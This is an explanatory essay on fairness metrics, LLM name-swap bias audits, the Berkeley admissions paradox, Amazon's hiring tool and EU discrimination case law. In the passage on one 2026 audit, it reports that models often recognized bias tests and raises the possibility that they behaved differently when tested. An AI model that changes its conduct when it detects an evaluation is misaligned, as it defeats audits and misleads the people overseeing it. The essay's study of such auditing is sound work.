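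Weinberger (2023) gives a better reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. He argues that tests for discrimination change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself. His argument is compatible with the view that race is a social construction, because an employer can react to a signal of race regardless of what race is. He adds that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question.

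This works well for a decision that someone makes at one moment from a file, but much less well for the law school model, where the effects of race build up over a student's whole education and no single signal in an application produces them. An analyst who wants to remove those effects still needs an account of what race is and which of its consequences are unjust. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived* similarly accepts that tests for discrimination are possible, but argues that they all need a sociological theory of race and a moral theory of fair treatment, and that researchers have rarely defended either. Weinberger and the critics therefore largely agree that a moral theory is needed.

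### Is it demographic parity in disguise?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal modeling behind counterfactual fairness adds little. They prove that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity. Such a model predicts from background factors, which they assume have the same distribution in every group, so its predictions also have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a simple admissions model with no hidden common causes. In that setting, the bank with approval rates of 56% and 38% would fail both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity.

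They also prove a kind of converse. Any model that satisfies demographic parity counts as counterfactually fair if its output is declared a background factor, which is allowed because the output has the same distribution in each group. Changing a person's group in the causal model doesn't change her background factors, so the prediction stays the same. A bank that defines similarity by its own model's decisions satisfies individual fairness in much the same way.

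Silva accepts the first result only for the simplest graphs, because it may not hold in more complicated ones or for path-specific versions. He rejects the second result because a background factor should represent a real cause, not whatever a model produces.

In his counterexample, each student has an actual test score and another that she would have had in the other group. The model predicts how many standard deviations her actual score is above her own group's average, so the predictions have the same distribution in both groups and demographic parity holds. If the two scores are perfectly correlated, a student who is one standard deviation above average would also have been one above average in the other group, and her prediction is counterfactually fair. If the correlation is 0.5, her expected position in the other group is only half a standard deviation above average, so her prediction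 would probably have been different. Nobody can measure this correlation, because no student has both scores.

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter suppose that someone has a model and can choose a causal story to go with it, and they acknowledge an earlier proof that demographic parity is not enough for counterfactual fairness once the story is fixed. Silva is right that people shouldn't choose causal stories for convenience, but a regulator who lets companies supply their own causal models should worry that they will. In the simplest setting, whatever counterfactual fairness requires beyond demographic parity depends on facts that cannot be learned from data.

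### Swapping names in language models

Researchers who test language models rarely draw a causal graph. They write a résumé or a patient's file, change the name or the stated group, and check whether the model's answer changes. This is a narrow path-specific test because it counts only the path from the perceived group to the answer as unfair. If segregation kept an applicant out of a good school, both versions of her résumé show the worse school. A language model can therefore pass this test while penalizing people for disadvantages whose effects Kusner and colleagues would remove from the prediction.

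Testers also have to decide where a swap makes sense. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of emergency triage, switches patients between female and male, but leaves out pregnancy and complaints of the ovaries, cervix, testicles and prostate. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a program that swaps "black" and "white" but leaves "Black Friday" and "White House" alone. Even these uncontroversial exceptions depend on knowing when a group matters.

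*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent hiring test, found that the direction of bias has changed. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings and had them answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The applicants in each pair differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, seven significantly favored Black names after a correction for multiple tests, two did so only before the correction, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favored men, by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favored women by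 5.80.

These gaps are averages, but counterfactual fairness is about individuals. For three of the models, the paper's counts also show how many pairs received different answers.

| Model | Gap in yes answers | Pairs with different answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points for white names | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 points for Black names | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points for Black names | 2.3% |

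With Llama-3.1-8B, the name changed the answer for more than one pair in seven, but most of the changes canceled out. Kusner and colleagues had warned that an average can hide strong discrimination in both directions. Some of these changes may be due to the particular names rather than race, though that distinction might not matter to an applicant who lost an interview because of her name.

Newer models show even smaller average gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, among them Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest difference between groups,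 or larger. The study could rule out even a small ranking penalty in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

Part of the reason may be that models recognize the test. When four applicants had identical files and names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equal. Asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. For rankings, the researchers therefore relied on disguised tests, in which the applicants also differed in quality. Asked an open question about these, the models called them fairness tests only 2% of the time.

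The result of a test also depends on which signal the tester chooses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on identical questions, it looked more favorable to Black users with some of these cues and less favorable with others. The wording around the signal can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job ad led models to favor non-white candidates, and language about cultural fit led them to do the opposite. These findings support Weinberger's point that a tester has to defend the choice of signal.

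A model can also treat every group equally badly. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on patients in pain, who varied across four races and two sexes. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, although the results for opioids were less precise than those for ratings of pain. But a white male patient got the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. At least some of these configurations must be giving patients the wrong dose, and a name-swap test can't identify which.

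### When the same answer is the wrong one

Name-swap tests are based on the assumption that a person's group should make no difference to the answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that sometimes it should. They report that Claude gave the military's fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested the white British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models reward a model for ignoring differences between groups, including one that rewards a model for being equally willing to go on a date with a person of any gender or age.

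Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. For half the questions in each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and for the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are descriptive, so facts or law determine the answers. One question is whether a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion, so the shop may refuse the cap but generally not the hijab. The other four sets are normative, and their answers depend on values. One example is whether there should be more effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation.

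"Difference awareness" is the share of the first kind of question that a model answers correctly. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero, although it would pass every name-swap test. A second measure, "contextual awareness", is lower when a model also treats groups differently where it shouldn't. It is the number of correct answers to the first kind of question, divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly favored a group in the second kind.

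Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored nearly perfectly on popular older benchmarks but seldom scored above 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness, sometimes on factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

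The problem persists in 2026 models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the normative questions, including three models from 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions where the answer key calls for treating groups differently. Random guessing would average 33%.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
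| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful assumptions | 17 | 42 | 38 |
| Offensive phrases | 27 | 50 | 13 |
| Affirmative action | 77 | 29 | 12 |
| Cultural appropriation | 40 | 63 | 56 |

The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so they might do better if they could reason first. Asking GPT-5.6 Luna to make sure its answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes cut its score on affirmative action from 77% to 5%. The same request lowered Kimi K2.6's score on all four subjects, but it raised GLM-5.1's score on offensive phrases from 13% to 51%.

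Zhang and colleagues think that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on formal equality because it is easier. They had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering the question. This raised GLM-5.1's score on affirmative action from 12% to 79%, and its accuracy across both kinds of question also rose. GPT-5.6 Luna's affirmative action score rose from 77% to 90%, but its overall accuracy fell. The paper's figures imply that Luna correctly treated groups alike in only 14% of the cases that called for it, down from 44%, so the method mostly made that model more likely to favor a group.

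A low score on the normative questions is also hard to interpret. Under the answer key, the correct response is to support extra recruitment of Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. A model whose answers reflect principled opposition to affirmative action gets the same mark as one that fails to detect the underrepresentation. Unlike a wrong answer about the shop's headwear ban, which is a mistake about American law, a wrong answer here may reflect a disagreement over values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect users to choose the question sets whose values they share and advise against averaging across sets.

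## Berkeley admissions and Amazon's hiring tool: what may justify a gap

In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the 4,321 women. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues reported in 1975 that the gap largely disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Researchers still use the case to argue about which factors may explain a gap between groups. Users of path-specific counterfactual fairness have to choose those factors themselves.

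### One set of counts, several answers

The best-known version of the data covers only the six largest departments. According to *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, a manual page for the statistics software R, these departments admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
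| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Women did better than men in four departments and slightly worse in two. More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. The other women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where a gap between two groups shrinks or reverses when we divide them into smaller groups.

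Summing up the six departments in one figure requires deciding how much each should count. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) weighted each department by its total number of applicants and got an admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women. One could also weight them by the number of women who applied, or by the number of men.

| Each department counts by its number of | Men's rate | Women's rate |
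| --- | --- | --- |
| Female applicants | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| All applicants | 38.7% | 43.0% |
| Male applicants | 44.5% | 51.6% |

The first row compares the 557 women admitted with the 555 who would have got in if each department had admitted women at the same rate as men. The rows differ because of department A, which had the only large gap and received 6% of the women's applications but 31% of the men's. Without it, the women's lead in the middle row would be about a tenth of a percentage point. So even people who agree to compare within departments can disagree about whether Berkeley treated the sexes equally or favored women.

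Averages can also hide opposite gaps in different departments. Of the 85 departments in the full data, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected from their applications, and six admitted significantly fewer men.

### May department explain the gap?

In Baumann and colleagues' equation, Q is admission. With no justifying factor J, the metric is demographic parity, and the six departments fail it by 14 percentage points. If J is department, the metric becomes conditional demographic parity, which the departments roughly satisfy. Both results come from the same table, which gives no reason to prefer either choice.

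One reason to accept department as a justification for the gap is that departments made the admissions decisions. A committee in the English department could not admit a woman who had applied to physics, and it could not create places for everyone who wanted to study English. If the complaint is that committees preferred men, the fair comparison is between the men and women each committee considered. Bickel and his colleagues made this comparison and concluded that the committees showed no pattern of discrimination. They attributed the overall gap to society steering women toward crowded fields long before they applied.

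But a department's past conduct can influence who applies to it. If women avoided engineering because engineers had treated earlier female students badly, someone comparing admission rates within departments would mistake the effect of that treatment for an innocent explanation of the gap. The women who applied anyway might also have been unusually well qualified, in which case an equal admission rate could be a sign of discrimination. And the university, not the committees, decides how many places to fund in each department. If it funded too few places in the fields that women preferred, women as a group could lose out even if every committee was fair.

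Whether department can justify the gap therefore depends partly on whose conduct we are judging. It is a reasonable justification for a committee that didn't drive women away, but a much weaker one for the university, which has to explain why the departments that attracted women had so few places relative to the number of applicants.

### What equal rates can hide

The statistician William Kruskal raised a different objection in an exchange with Bickel. He pointed out that an unrecorded factor, such as the state where applicants lived, might affect both which department they chose and whether it admitted them. Comparing men and women within a department could then give the wrong answer even about the committee. Suppose a department prefers residents of its own state and makes these decisions:

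| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State residents | 18 of 30 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 18 of 60 (30%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Whole department | 36 of 90 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |

The department's admission rate is 10 points lower for women than for men in both rows, but its overall rates are equal because a larger share of the women are residents. An auditor with records of residence could discover this. The Berkeley data contain only sex, department and decision, so nobody can use them to check for the effect of residence, or of technical skills that might influence both which department an applicant chooses and whether she is admitted.

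*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* concludes that, if such hidden factors exist, fairness is "undecidable" from these data. The counts are consistent with sex having no direct effect on any decision, but also with large effects in either direction. According to the paper's formula, if every applicant had applied to department A, being a woman could have lowered the chance of admission by as much as 84 percentage points or raised it by as much as 80. The range is so wide because 94% of the women and 69% of the men did not apply to department A, so nobody knows whether it would have admitted them.

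These bounds allow for hidden factors of any strength, and effects close to them are implausible. But they show how much the conclusion that the committees were not biased depends on an assumption Bickel and his colleagues had to make, that no hidden factor influenced both the choice of department and the decision.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Lawyers have taken up the Berkeley comparison as a model for evidence in court. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose conditional demographic disparity as a baseline statistic for European discrimination cases that involve automated decisions. It requires two shares, calculated among people who have the same attributes R, such as having applied to the same department:

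A_R = (protected people who get the favorable decision) / (everyone who gets it)

D_R = (protected people who get the unfavorable decision) / (everyone who gets it)

The protected group suffers a disparity if D_R is greater than A_R. If the two are equal, there is no disparity and each group has the same approval rate, which is what conditional demographic parity requires.

The proposal fits European practice. The EU's Court of Justice has said that the best comparison covers both the people a rule favors and the people it disadvantages. Courts often lack records of who would have repaid a loan or done a job well, and the statistic doesn't need them. The choice of R also lets a defendant argue that a legitimate factor explains the gap.

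*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* contrasts this with a cruder test, which it calls "negative dominance" and finds in the language of many judgments. Under that test, a protected group must make up more than half of the losers and less than half of the winners. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees takes a benefit away from all 10 Black employees. The test would no longer be met if the company also took the benefit away from just 10 white employees. The test works tolerably for women, who are about half of the population, but it gives small minorities little protection.

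At Berkeley, women were 32% of the applicants the six departments admitted (557 of 1,755) and 46% of those they rejected (1,278 of 2,771). This 14-point gap counts as demographic disparity but not as negative dominance, which would require women to be more than half of those rejected. The next step is to repeat the calculation within each department.

| Department | Women among the admitted | Women among the rejected | Disparity against women |
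| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15% | 6% | −9 points |
| B | 5% | 4% | −1 point |
| C | 63% | 66% | 3 points |
| D | 49% | 47% | −2 points |
| E | 64% | 68% | 4 points |
| F | 52% | 47% | −5 points |
| Average, weighted by applicants | 41% | 39% | −2 points |

After conditioning on department, the disparity is 2 points in women's favor. (*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* prints averages of 42% and 40%, because its table lists 313 men admitted to department B instead of 353.)

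The size of the disparity is hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the group. In department A, women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's, but the disparity was only 9 points because few women applied. In the paper's own example, an employer refuses to hire men with beards, and all Sikh men have beards, so the rule excludes every one of them. But Sikhs are about 0.8% of British men, and 37% of British men have facial hair, so Sikhs make up about 2% of the men excluded and none of the rest, a disparity of 2 points. This has the right sign, which is an improvement on negative dominance, but a judge who saw only its size might think the rule harmless. Reporting each group's approval rate alongside the disparity would prevent this mistake.

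Wachter and her co-authors leave the verdict to a judge, who must decide which groups to compare, whom the rule affects, which factors may go into R, how large a disparity is too large, and whether the defendant has an objective justification. Their statistic has no cutoff, unlike the American rule of thumb that compares selection rates with a four-fifths threshold. They prefer to report the size of a gap instead of its statistical significance, because a system applied to millions of people will produce statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter.

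They also defend the metric with a thought experiment. Suppose a university ranks the men and women in each department by an appropriate standard and admits the same top share of each. They argue that this looks lawful, and that any decisions satisfying conditional demographic parity can be described as the result of such a procedure. The argument is weaker than it seems, because the description fits all such decisions only if any ranking is allowed, even that of a college that vets one group's applicants and picks from the other at random.

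In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues applied the statistic and demographic parity to models trained on the COMPAS data and two other standard datasets. A bias-reduction method performed differently on each, and they concluded that whether a model is legally fair depends on the case and the justification offered.

### Amazon's résumé tool

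In the Berkeley case, people dispute whether the department applicants chose may justify a gap in admissions. With Amazon's hiring tool, the recorded outcome is itself in doubt. Weerts and colleagues describe a résumé-selection model that Amazon was developing in 2017. The company had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and the model reproduced that pattern. It marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as playing on a women's chess team or attending a women's college. Amazon said it never used the tool.

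The pattern has at least two possible explanations. Past hiring decisions may have been a poor measure of ability because recruiters overlooked capable women. Or society may have discouraged women from technical careers, so fewer of them had the skills.

| | Ability mismeasured | Opportunity unequal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men with the skills | 40 | 40 |
| Women with the skills | 40 | 20 |
| Men hired, all of them skilled | 40 | 40 |
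| Women hired, all of them skilled | 20 | 20 |

The hiring records are the same in both columns, so any metric that uses only those records gives the same result for both. A model that copied past decisions perfectly would recommend 40 men and 20 women, which fails demographic parity. It would satisfy equalized odds with no errors, because the metric counts rejecting a woman as correct if the company also rejected her. In the first column, however, the model would miss half of the skilled women and none of the skilled men. If anyone had a record of skill, the model would fail equalized odds calculated from that record.

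As with the bank's loans, anyone who uses equalized odds to defend the tool has to accept the recorded outcome, here past hiring, as a good reason for the gap. A critic who insists on demographic parity may reject that reason on factual or moral grounds. If her objection is moral, proof that the records are accurate won't change her mind.

The remedies differ too. If recruiters overlooked skilled women, Amazon could recommend 40 women who could all do the job. If opportunity was unequal, 20 of those 40 women would lack the skills, and Amazon would have to train them or accept weaker work. Amazon could instead reach demographic parity by recommending only 20 men, but this would be leveling down, because 20 skilled men would lose a recommendation and no woman would benefit.

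A shortage of female applicants may not be enough to explain why Amazon's tool penalized the word "women's". If Amazon had hired the same share of female applicants as of male applicants, a model that compared successful with unsuccessful applicants would have had no basis for the penalty. It would learn the penalty if women were hired less often than the rest of their résumés predicted. A model that instead rated applicants by their resemblance to past employees could learn it from the shortage alone, because most of those employees were men.

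### Preserving or transforming bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, divide fairness metrics into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" ones, according to how they handle bias that already exists. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to stop ongoing discrimination and also to change society and achieve substantive equality. They therefore recommend bias transforming metrics for decisions about individuals. They add that the results of a bias preserving metric can create a presumption of discrimination, which its user may then have to justify.

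A model that perfectly copies past decisions always satisfies equalized odds, however biased those decisions were, so that metric preserves whatever gap the records contain. The same model fails demographic parity whenever past decisions favored the groups at different rates, so meeting that metric requires departing from those decisions.

Conditional demographic parity doesn't fit neatly into either class because its effect depends on the condition. If the condition were department, a model that copied Berkeley's decisions would roughly pass, and the 14-point gap would remain. If the condition were the recorded outcome, the metric would become equalized odds. Whoever chooses the justifying factor therefore determines how much of the gap remains. The division into two classes helps describe the consequences of that choice, but it gives no independent reason for making it.

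The word "bias" also implies that a gap is wrong. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, so an accurate model would refer far more women for treatment and fail demographic parity. Nobody would want to remove this gap in referrals. One has to decide that a gap ought to change before preferring a transforming metric.

Wachter and colleagues do give such a reason, the purpose of EU law. A company that accepts their reading of the law should at least start by questioning the gaps in its data. But that reading comes from outside the metrics, as we would expect from the emptiness claim. It also doesn't decide between demographic parity and a version conditioned on department, and the two give opposite results for Berkeley.

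### Do the data reflect people as they are?

In 2016 the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguished the qualities that a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from the features that the data record. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, a designer has to assume how they relate to the features. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that people differ in these qualities about as much as they differ in the data. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in these qualities, so any gap between groups in the data is a distortion. The first supports individual fairness with a similarity function based on the data, and the second supports demographic parity.

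Two careful designers might therefore build different systems from the same records. For Amazon, the two assumptions seem to match the two explanations. If recruiters overlooked skilled women, the groups were equal in ability and the records were wrong, but if opportunity was unequal, the records accurately showed who had the skills.

But the match depends on which quality the company cares about. If the women who lacked the skills could have learned them in a year as easily as the men had, then "what you see is what you get" is true of present skill and "we're all equal" is true of potential. Both assumptions describe the applicants correctly, so Amazon still has to decide whether to select for skill or potential. Both assumptions can also be false. If 30 women had the skills and recruiters hired 20, the groups differed in skill and the records exaggerated the difference.

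Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Amazon could have asked applicants for samples of their work and had assessors grade them without names. If 40 men and 40 women proved able, a model that picked exactly those 80 people would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, so nobody would need to choose between them. If only 20 women did, the samples would confirm the old records, and the company would still have to decide whether it should pay for training that schools and earlier employers had given mostly to men.

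## How the EU's Court of Justice decides what should be equal

Weerts and colleagues consider what would have happened if Amazon had used its résumé tool in the EU. A woman the tool rejected could have sued for sex discrimination in a national court. That court could have asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law requires, then applied the answer to the facts. To answer such questions, the Court of Justice has often had to decide who should be equal to whom, and in what respect.

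### The steps of a claim

The claimant first has to link her rejection to a protected characteristic. If the tool used applicants' sex, she claims direct discrimination, which a company can justify only under a few exceptions written into the law. If it used something else that put women at a disadvantage, she normally claims indirect discrimination, which is much easier to justify. She does not have to prove in either case that anyone meant to discriminate.

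The Court treats a proxy as the characteristic itself when the two are inseparable. In Dekker, it held that discrimination because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination. But in Jyske Finans, where a lender made extra identity checks on customers born outside the EU, the Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. An auditor can measure how closely a proxy follows a characteristic, but the Court has never named a percentage at which the two become inseparable. It is therefore uncertain how the Court would classify a penalty for attending a women's college.

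The claim must also fall within the scope of EU law. At work, the law covers racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services such as loans and insurance, the directives cover only racial or ethnic origin (Directive 2000/43/EC) and sex (Directive 2004/113/EC). A bank that approves loans for far fewer old people than young people would therefore not breach these directives, although national law may be stricter. Income is not a protected characteristic in either area. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, adds that an AI system may sort people into new classes that don't correlate with any protected characteristic, in which case most non-discrimination statutes would not apply, however unfair the result.

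The Court's approach also leaves a gap where characteristics combine. In Parris, the Court held that a claimant who could not prove discrimination by age or by sexual orientation separately could not prove it by combining them. An auditor can easily calculate a model's error rate for older gay men, but under this ruling that figure alone would not support a claim.

Next, the claimant needs enough evidence of a disadvantage for the court to presume discrimination. She may use statistics or other evidence, and for direct discrimination she may compare herself with a hypothetical man. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the law defines indirect discrimination by the disadvantage that a rule "would" cause, so an auditor can look for it before anyone is harmed. Finding evidence afterward is often hard. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by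 algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a bank that turns down loan applications on its website. A woman the bank rejects can't see why it rejected her or how many other women it rejected. According to Weerts and colleagues, a defendant's refusal to disclose information can help establish the presumption.

The burden of proof then shifts to the company. If the discrimination is indirect, the company can still justify the rule, but not if a less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim.

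| Step | Question | What a statistic can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground | Did the decision depend on a protected characteristic or something inseparable from it? | Show how closely a proxy follows the characteristic |
| Scope | Does EU law cover this characteristic in this area? | Nothing |
| Disadvantage | Did the rule put the group at a particular disadvantage? | Compare the groups' rates |
| Burden of proof | Is there enough evidence to presume discrimination? | Help to create the presumption or rebut it |
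| Justification | Was the rule an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim? | Show how well the rule works, and whether an alternative works as well with a smaller gap |

If Amazon had two tools that picked good engineers equally well, and one had half the gap between men and women, that would be strong evidence that the other tool was unnecessary. But a high accuracy score would prove little if recruiters had overlooked skilled women, because the score would measure only how well the tool copied the recruiters. No statistic can establish that an aim is legitimate or how much disadvantage it justifies.

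### Neutral rules that disadvantage women

Bilka, a German department store, kept many part-time workers out of its pension scheme. The rule didn't mention sex, but far more women than men worked part-time. In 1986, the Court held that such a rule violates the principle of equal pay unless the employer can explain it by objective factors unrelated to sex. Weerts and colleagues credit this ruling with introducing the concept of indirect discrimination.

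The Court compared women with men, although the store could say that it treated all full-time workers alike and all part-time workers alike. In terms of Baumann and colleagues' equation for group metrics, the store wanted working hours to be the justifying factor J. The Court started without any J and made the store argue for one. This partly answers the emptiness claim, because it settles who has to defend a justifying factor, though not which factors are good enough. Someone who publishes a fairness metric for a model usually has no such duty.

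*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the same ruling, the Court refused to make Bilka design its scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. An employer must justify a rule that disadvantages women, but the Court did not require it to make up for disadvantages that arise at home.

The Kalliri case, decided in 2017, concerned a real police height requirement like the one Waldron used to illustrate Westen's argument. Greece rejected all police recruits shorter than 1.70 meters. The Court found that this disadvantaged "far more women than men", so the outcome depended on whether police officers need to be tall. The Court doubted that they do, because not all police work requires physical strength and strength doesn't necessarily depend on height. It added that Greece could have tested candidates' fitness directly.

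In Kalliri the gap was so large that the Court didn't need a threshold. Seymour-Smith was a closer case, about a British rule that employees could claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. In 1999 the Court said that these figures did not appear to show that a "considerably smaller percentage" of women qualified.

The result depends partly on how the gap is expressed. Women qualified at 89% of the rate for men, which sounds close to equal, but 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men failed to qualify, so women were 1.4 times as likely to lack protection. The Court also said a smaller gap could count if it lasted a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found that this gap had lasted long enough to be considerable, though they accepted the government's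 justification for the rule. The judges agreed about the numbers, the groups and the legal test, but still disagreed about whether there was a disadvantage to justify.

### An accurate prediction that insurers may not use

On average, women live longer than men and cause fewer serious car accidents, and European insurers used to set their prices accordingly. Directive 2004/113/EC prohibited this but let countries exempt insurers whose prices relied on accurate statistics. The Court struck down the exemption in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats.

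Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of men and women, and expects to pay €400 a year in claims for the average woman and €600 for the average man. It could charge women €400 and men €600, which makes the price equal in relation to risk. Or it could charge everyone €500, which makes the price itself equal but means that women pay 125% of their expected cost and men 83%. The principle "treat likes alike" permits either, depending on whether a man and a woman of the same age count as alike.

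The Court took its answer from the directive, whose purpose was to have the same prices for both sexes. It therefore treated men and women as comparable for insurance, and a permanent exemption contradicted that purpose. The Court did not have to find that the insurers' statistics were wrong. In this respect the ruling goes against the view that a calibrated risk score is fair whatever information it uses. An insurer that drops sex from its model may overestimate risk for women and underestimate it for men, and under Test-Achats it cannot correct this by charging women less because they are women.

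*The Neutrality Fallacy* argues that a model may sometimes use a protected characteristic if this leaves nobody worse off. For example, heart disease can present differently in women, so a model that knows a patient's sex may diagnose both sexes better. But the paper argues that a fixed bonus or penalty for belonging to a group is almost certainly unlawful where the characteristic doesn't cause the outcome, even if it makes the scores more accurate.

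### Headscarves and the choice of comparator

In the Achbita and WABE cases, employers prohibited all visible signs of religious, political or philosophical belief at work, and Muslim women who wore headscarves challenged the rule. Whether such a rule is direct or indirect discrimination depends on whom the women are compared with. A company might have 100 employees, of whom 40 are religious, including 10 whose religions require visible religious clothing.

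| Comparison | Affected | Not affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious employees | 10 | 30 |
| Nonreligious employees | 0 | 60 |
| Employees whose religion requires visible clothing | 10 | 0 |
| All other employees | 0 | 90 |

In the first two rows, most religious employees can comply with the rule, so it does not seem to single out religion. In the last two rows, the rule affects everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The Court treated such rules as indirect discrimination, so the employers could try to justify them. Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General (an adviser to the Court), called this "false neutrality", because anyone could predict which minorities the rule would shut out of jobs.

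Both comparisons in the table use the same ten people. More data about the company would not help a judge choose between the comparisons, because the disagreement is about whether "religion" means having a religion or following a particular one. In Müller, which it decided together with WABE, the Court reached a different result. A shop had banned only large, conspicuous signs, and the Court said that this could be direct discrimination, so a woman in a headscarf has a stronger claim against an employer who bans fewer signs.

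The same problem can arise with fairness metrics. If a hiring model rejects every applicant from a small denomination but treats other religious applicants normally, an auditor who compares religious with nonreligious applicants may find only a small gap. Calculating the metric for each denomination could reveal the problem, but many denominations would have too few applicants for reliable rates.

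### Whom to raise and whom to lower

A court that finds unequal treatment could restore equality by extending the benefit to the disadvantaged group or by taking it away from the favored one. In Milkova, the Court considered a Bulgarian law that protected employees with certain disabilities from dismissal, but not civil servants with the same disabilities. It said that if the difference was unjustified, the disadvantaged group must get the same advantages as the favored group until the state adopts measures that restore equal treatment.

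In Cresco, the Court applied this to a private employer. Austria gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. The Court ruled that the employer had to extend the holiday to its other workers and could not withdraw it from the churches' members. Weerts and colleagues see this as one of the few places where the Court clearly answers "equal to what?", with the most advantaged group as the standard.

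A metric that measures only the gap can't express this answer, because leveling down also closes the gap, and some fairness algorithms do level down. But the Court's rule applies only until the legislature restores equality, which it may do at a lower level. Austria did so in 2019, when it abolished the Good Friday holiday and let every worker choose the date of one day of their existing annual leave. Milkova and Cresco therefore determine what a worker can claim before the legislature acts, but not how generous the eventual equality should be.

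### Quotas and separate thresholds

A company whose model fails demographic parity or equalized odds can often meet the metric by setting a different threshold for each group. An applicant rejected because of this could claim direct discrimination. The company might answer that it was taking positive action, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. EU law allows member states to adopt such measures but generally does not require them, and the Court has been strict about quotas.

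*The Neutrality Fallacy* reviews the main cases:

| Case | Policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalanke (1995) | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the job if women are underrepresented | Unlawful |
| Marschall (1997) | The same preference, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
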